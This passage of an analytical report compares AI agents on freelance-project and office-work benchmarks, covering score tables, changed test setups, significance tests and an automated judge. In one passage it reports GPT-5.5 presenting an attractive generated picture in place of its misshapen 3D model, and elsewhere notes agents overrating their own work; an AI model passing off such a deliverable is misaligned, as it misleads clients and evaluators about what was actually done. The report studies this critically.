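| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

### How the makers' places changed

Manus 1.5 passed six projects, the same number as version 1.0, and Manus 1.6 Max passed seven. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with nine, and Opus 4.6, with ten, overtook Manus.

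One extra project is too little to show that Manus improved, but three similar results make it less likely that it passed six projects in the first run by luck. A system that passed three projects on average would pass six or more only about one time in twelve, and would very rarely do so three times in a row. Luck in the choice of projects could still have affected the results, since all three runs used the same 240.

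Manus's flat RLI score also counts slightly against Butterfly Effect's strategy of relying on other companies' models, since those models improved over this period. However, chance could easily have hidden a gain of two or three projects.

Google stayed near the bottom. Gemini 3 Pro passed three projects, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same number as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed five with its default setting and six with a setting labelled "medium". That one-project difference between two runs of the same model equals the gap between Manus and Grok 4 in October. Scale Labs lists no successor to Grok 4, so xAI's later place is unknown.

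Opus 4.6 led Manus 1.0 by four projects, which is the same as Manus's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original ranking and no more conclusive. The first scores clearly above Manus's came in July 2026, but by then the researchers had also changed how they ran the models.

### The July 2026 setup

For the July runs, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its maker's coding agent. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, both of which programmers use for everyday work. The researchers added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, so that the models could operate graphical programs as well as the command line.

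The machine was still a Linux desktop but now came with more than 30 professional applications. They included Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, GIMP and Inkscape for design, Kdenlive for video, and Audacity and MuseScore for audio.

Each project could take up to 24 hours, compared with one hour in the 2025 computer-use setup. Models could also use an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics processor, for jobs such as rendering an animation. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The researchers turned on each model's extended reasoning, which lets it work through a problem for longer before it acts.

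They then added a second AI agent as a critic. The first agent, the worker, produces a deliverable. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises, and the two repeat this until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out.

The Center for AI Safety says that worker agents tend to overrate their own output. Many of the 2025 deliverables were incomplete, and a critic that opened every file should catch a missing model or a video that stops too early. It would have more trouble with a plausible-looking floor plan with the walls in the wrong places.

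These changes also blur the 2025 distinction between products and models, because in July 2026 every model had software from its own maker, plus a reviewer.

### Better models or better setups

It is unclear how much of the rise from 10 passes to 38 came from better models and how much from better setups, because both changed at once. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks. The newer Opus 4.8 ran in a different scaffold, with a critic, a graphics processor and a 24-hour limit. The researchers have not published a run of Opus 4.6 in the new setup, or of Fable 5 in the old one. They say the critic improved results in practice but give no scores with and without it.

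Some indirect evidence comes from Opus 4.5, which already had the extra time and software that Brand and Burnham describe but passed only nine projects. Those changes alone were therefore not enough to produce scores like those of July. The three July models also passed different numbers of projects (15, 20 and 38) with the same desktop, time limit and critic loop, so those shared features can't explain the differences between them.

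Even a complete set of runs might not show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the setup, because the setup's effect could depend on the model. Suppose an old model passed five projects in the old setup and eight in the new one, while a new model passed 12 and 38. The new setup would add three projects for the old model and 26 for the new one. A critic in particular could have this effect, since a list of faults helps only a model that can fix them.

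Training data is a less serious problem. Even if Fable 5 had passed all ten public projects only because it had trained on them, it would still have passed 28 others, more than Opus 4.8's total.

The published examples show improvement that the automation rate doesn't count. In the tree-care video project, which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 2025, the newer models' animations are smoother and fit the voice-over better. In the apartment project, the floor plans are more accurate and the 3D models more detailed. Fable 5 also made a much better engagement ring than earlier systems did, but it simplified the prongs that hold the stone. The Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept Fable 5's work on any of these three projects.

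GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could have thought the job was nearly done.

### How 16.1% became 15.8%

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% in *AISN #76*, an early July 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The US government had interrupted the test. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and three days later the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using it, because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

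Evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The reported score fits only 35 passes, which is 16.06% of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, the worst case The Decoder reports. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, so the interruption is unlikely to have removed mostly hard jobs.

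The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240. The simplest explanation is that the researchers tested Fable 5 on the remaining 22 projects once access returned and it passed three, close to the 3.5 expected at its earlier rate. The Center for AI Safety's update doesn't explain the revision, and a changed verdict on one of the first 218 projects could also have affected the figure.

### A lead of 18 projects

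Fable 5 passed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. In October 2025, all six systems had been within four projects of each other. A standard test divides the difference between two pass rates by the standard error of that difference. The combined pass rate of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is 58 out of 480, or 12.08%, so:

z = (0.1583 − 0.0833) / √(0.1208 × 0.8792 × 2/240) ≈ 2.5

If the two systems were equally good, a gap this wide in either direction would appear about 1% of the time. For Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same formula gives a z of 1.4, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

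The formula treats the results as two separate samples, although both systems attempted the same projects. The sign test accounts for this and leads to the same conclusion. Even if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had no passes in common, the split would be 38 to 20, with a p-value of about 0.03, and any shared passes would lower the p-value. The gap between Manus and Gemini was not significant at any possible overlap.

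The unequal budgets make the lead harder to interpret. Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project and Opus 4.8 only $50. The researchers gave Fable 5 more because it charges more per token, and they set both limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. If Fable 5's tokens cost less than three times as much as Opus 4.8's, it had more room for revisions on the projects that reached the limit.

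A buyer would also care about cost. If every project reached its spending limit, all 240 would cost $36,000 with Fable 5, or about $950 per pass, and $12,000 with Opus 4.8, or $600 per pass. The real costs must have been lower, but the Center for AI Safety hasn't published them. The July comparison therefore supports the claim that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 when it had a larger budget, but it is weaker evidence of how the two would compare on equal budgets.

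Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by five projects, more than the gap between first and last in the 2025 ranking, but the z for that lead is only 0.9 because chance produces larger gaps when systems pass more projects. Two equally good systems will typically differ by about three projects if each passes about 2% of 240, and by about nine if each passes 20%.

In the November results, Opus 5.5 passed 51 projects and GPT-6 Astra passed 50. Manus and Grok 4 were also one project apart in 2025, but the gap is even less informative now than it was then. Fable 5.1, with 43 passes, can't be statistically distinguished from either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects, and its lead of 48 over Opus 5.5 is statistically significant (z = 4.7).

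The four November scores come with less detail about the setup, which Anthropic leaves to the model's system card. But the product page gives the effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into an answer. Fable 5.2 ran at "high", although it has a higher "xhigh" setting, and the other three ran at their highest available settings. So Fable 5.2's lead didn't come from turning its effort up further than its rivals'.

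### An AI judge that got the order roughly right

At the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, human graders need about 91 hours to evaluate all of one system's deliverables twice. The researchers therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The researchers tuned the judge on Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these systems' work, and the researchers set a single threshold so that the judge passed about the same share. They then used the judge on two models they had not used for tuning.

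| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 2.3 |

The judge's ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With only a handful of models, swapping one or two neighbouring pairs is enough to lower the correlation to about 0.90.

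Much of that success came from placing GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 well above the older models, which wasn't hard because human evaluators passed two or three times as much of the newer models' work. The judge was less useful for comparing the two newer models, which it put two projects apart while human evaluators put them five apart. Its accuracy on the older models isn't evidence that it is reliable, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that result.

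The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because grading this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

The critic loop may have contributed too. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 revised their work until an AI critic approved it or the budget ran out. This would remove only the faults an AI can detect, so a second AI would find little to object to, even in work a person would reject. The researchers haven't tested this, but they could by giving the judge deliverables the same model produced with and without a critic.

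Automated grading would not have helped with the October 2025 ranking. The automated judge's pass count was too high by a factor of 2.9 for one model and 2.3 for the other. Errors that uneven would have reordered systems one project apart.

### The same models on office work

Three of the six original systems were also tested on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and two ranked near the top of the first version of APEX, released the same autumn. The data company Mercor built that version from 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and primary medical care, and Vidgen and colleagues (2025) present it in *The AI Productivity Index*. The first results from both tests left out Manus, ChatGPT agent and Sonnet 4.5, so they can't show whether Manus deserved first place.

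| Test | What the score measures | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Work that people judged at least as good as the professional's | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| GDPval | Work that experts preferred to the professional's or judged equal | About 39% | About 24% | About 25% |
| APEX | Share of expert-written criteria met, according to an AI judge | 64.2% | 61.3% | Not in the top three |

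GPT-5 was one project behind Grok 4 on the RLI but ahead of it on both GDPval and APEX. On GDPval, GPT-5 led by about 15 percentage points across 220 graded tasks, which is too much to put down to chance. Grok 4 fell to last of the three on that test, though only about a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. On APEX, Grok 4 came second overall, and Google's best score was 60.4%, from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

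Gemini 2.5 Pro was never first among these three, and GPT-5 was never last. Otherwise, the order depends on the test. Grok 4 led GPT-5 by one project on the RLI, and a gap that small is easily reversed.

GPT-5's larger lead on GDPval is probably due mainly to the kind of work tested. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the finished work is usually a Microsoft Office file or a PDF, such as a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. The RLI has few writing jobs and many that need video, drawings or 3D models. The shared media generators would have reduced the differences between the three models on those media jobs.

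GPT-5.2's results show that a good result on office work is a poor predictor of success on multimedia projects. On GDPval, its work matched or beat the expert's 71% of the time at its highest effort setting, up from about 39% for GPT-5. On the RLI, GPT-5.2 passed five or six projects, one or two more than GPT-5. The effort settings differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide difference.

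Brand and Burnham give two reasons for the low RLI scores: the projects take people longer, and AI models are weaker at visual and audio work than at text. The July results support the second reason more than the first. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken people, the models' pass rates were flat or slightly higher on the longer projects. The models still failed at some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but could finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

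GDPval's results also depend on how the models ran. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and it tested Claude through Anthropic's website. Brand and Burnham point out that it published no such details for Gemini and Grok. Either the models or the software around them could therefore have caused the missing files in Gemini's and Grok's work. On the RLI, both models used the same scaffold as GPT-5.

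The grading method can also change the ranking. APEX gives partial credit, so a model that meets 64% of the criteria scores 64%, even if the missing ones would make a client reject the work. On the RLI, the same deliverable would fail. A model that usually gets most things right can therefore rank above one that occasionally gets everything right under partial credit, but below it under pass-or-fail grading.

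AA-Briefcase shows the effect of grading separately from the choice of tasks, because it scores the same tasks in two ways. It is a recent test of office work run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. When graded against a rubric, Fable 5.2 came first of the five models that Anthropic lists, meeting 66.1% of the criteria, and Opus 5.5 came fourth with 61.2%. By Elo score, Opus 5.5 came first with 1,800 and Fable 5.2 second with 1,785. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the Elo comparison relies on a judge's view of the whole deliverable. The RLI also relies on an overall judgment, but there Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, so the type of grading doesn't fully explain the rankings.

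Epoch AI has tried a more direct test by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average of 65% on its rubric, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
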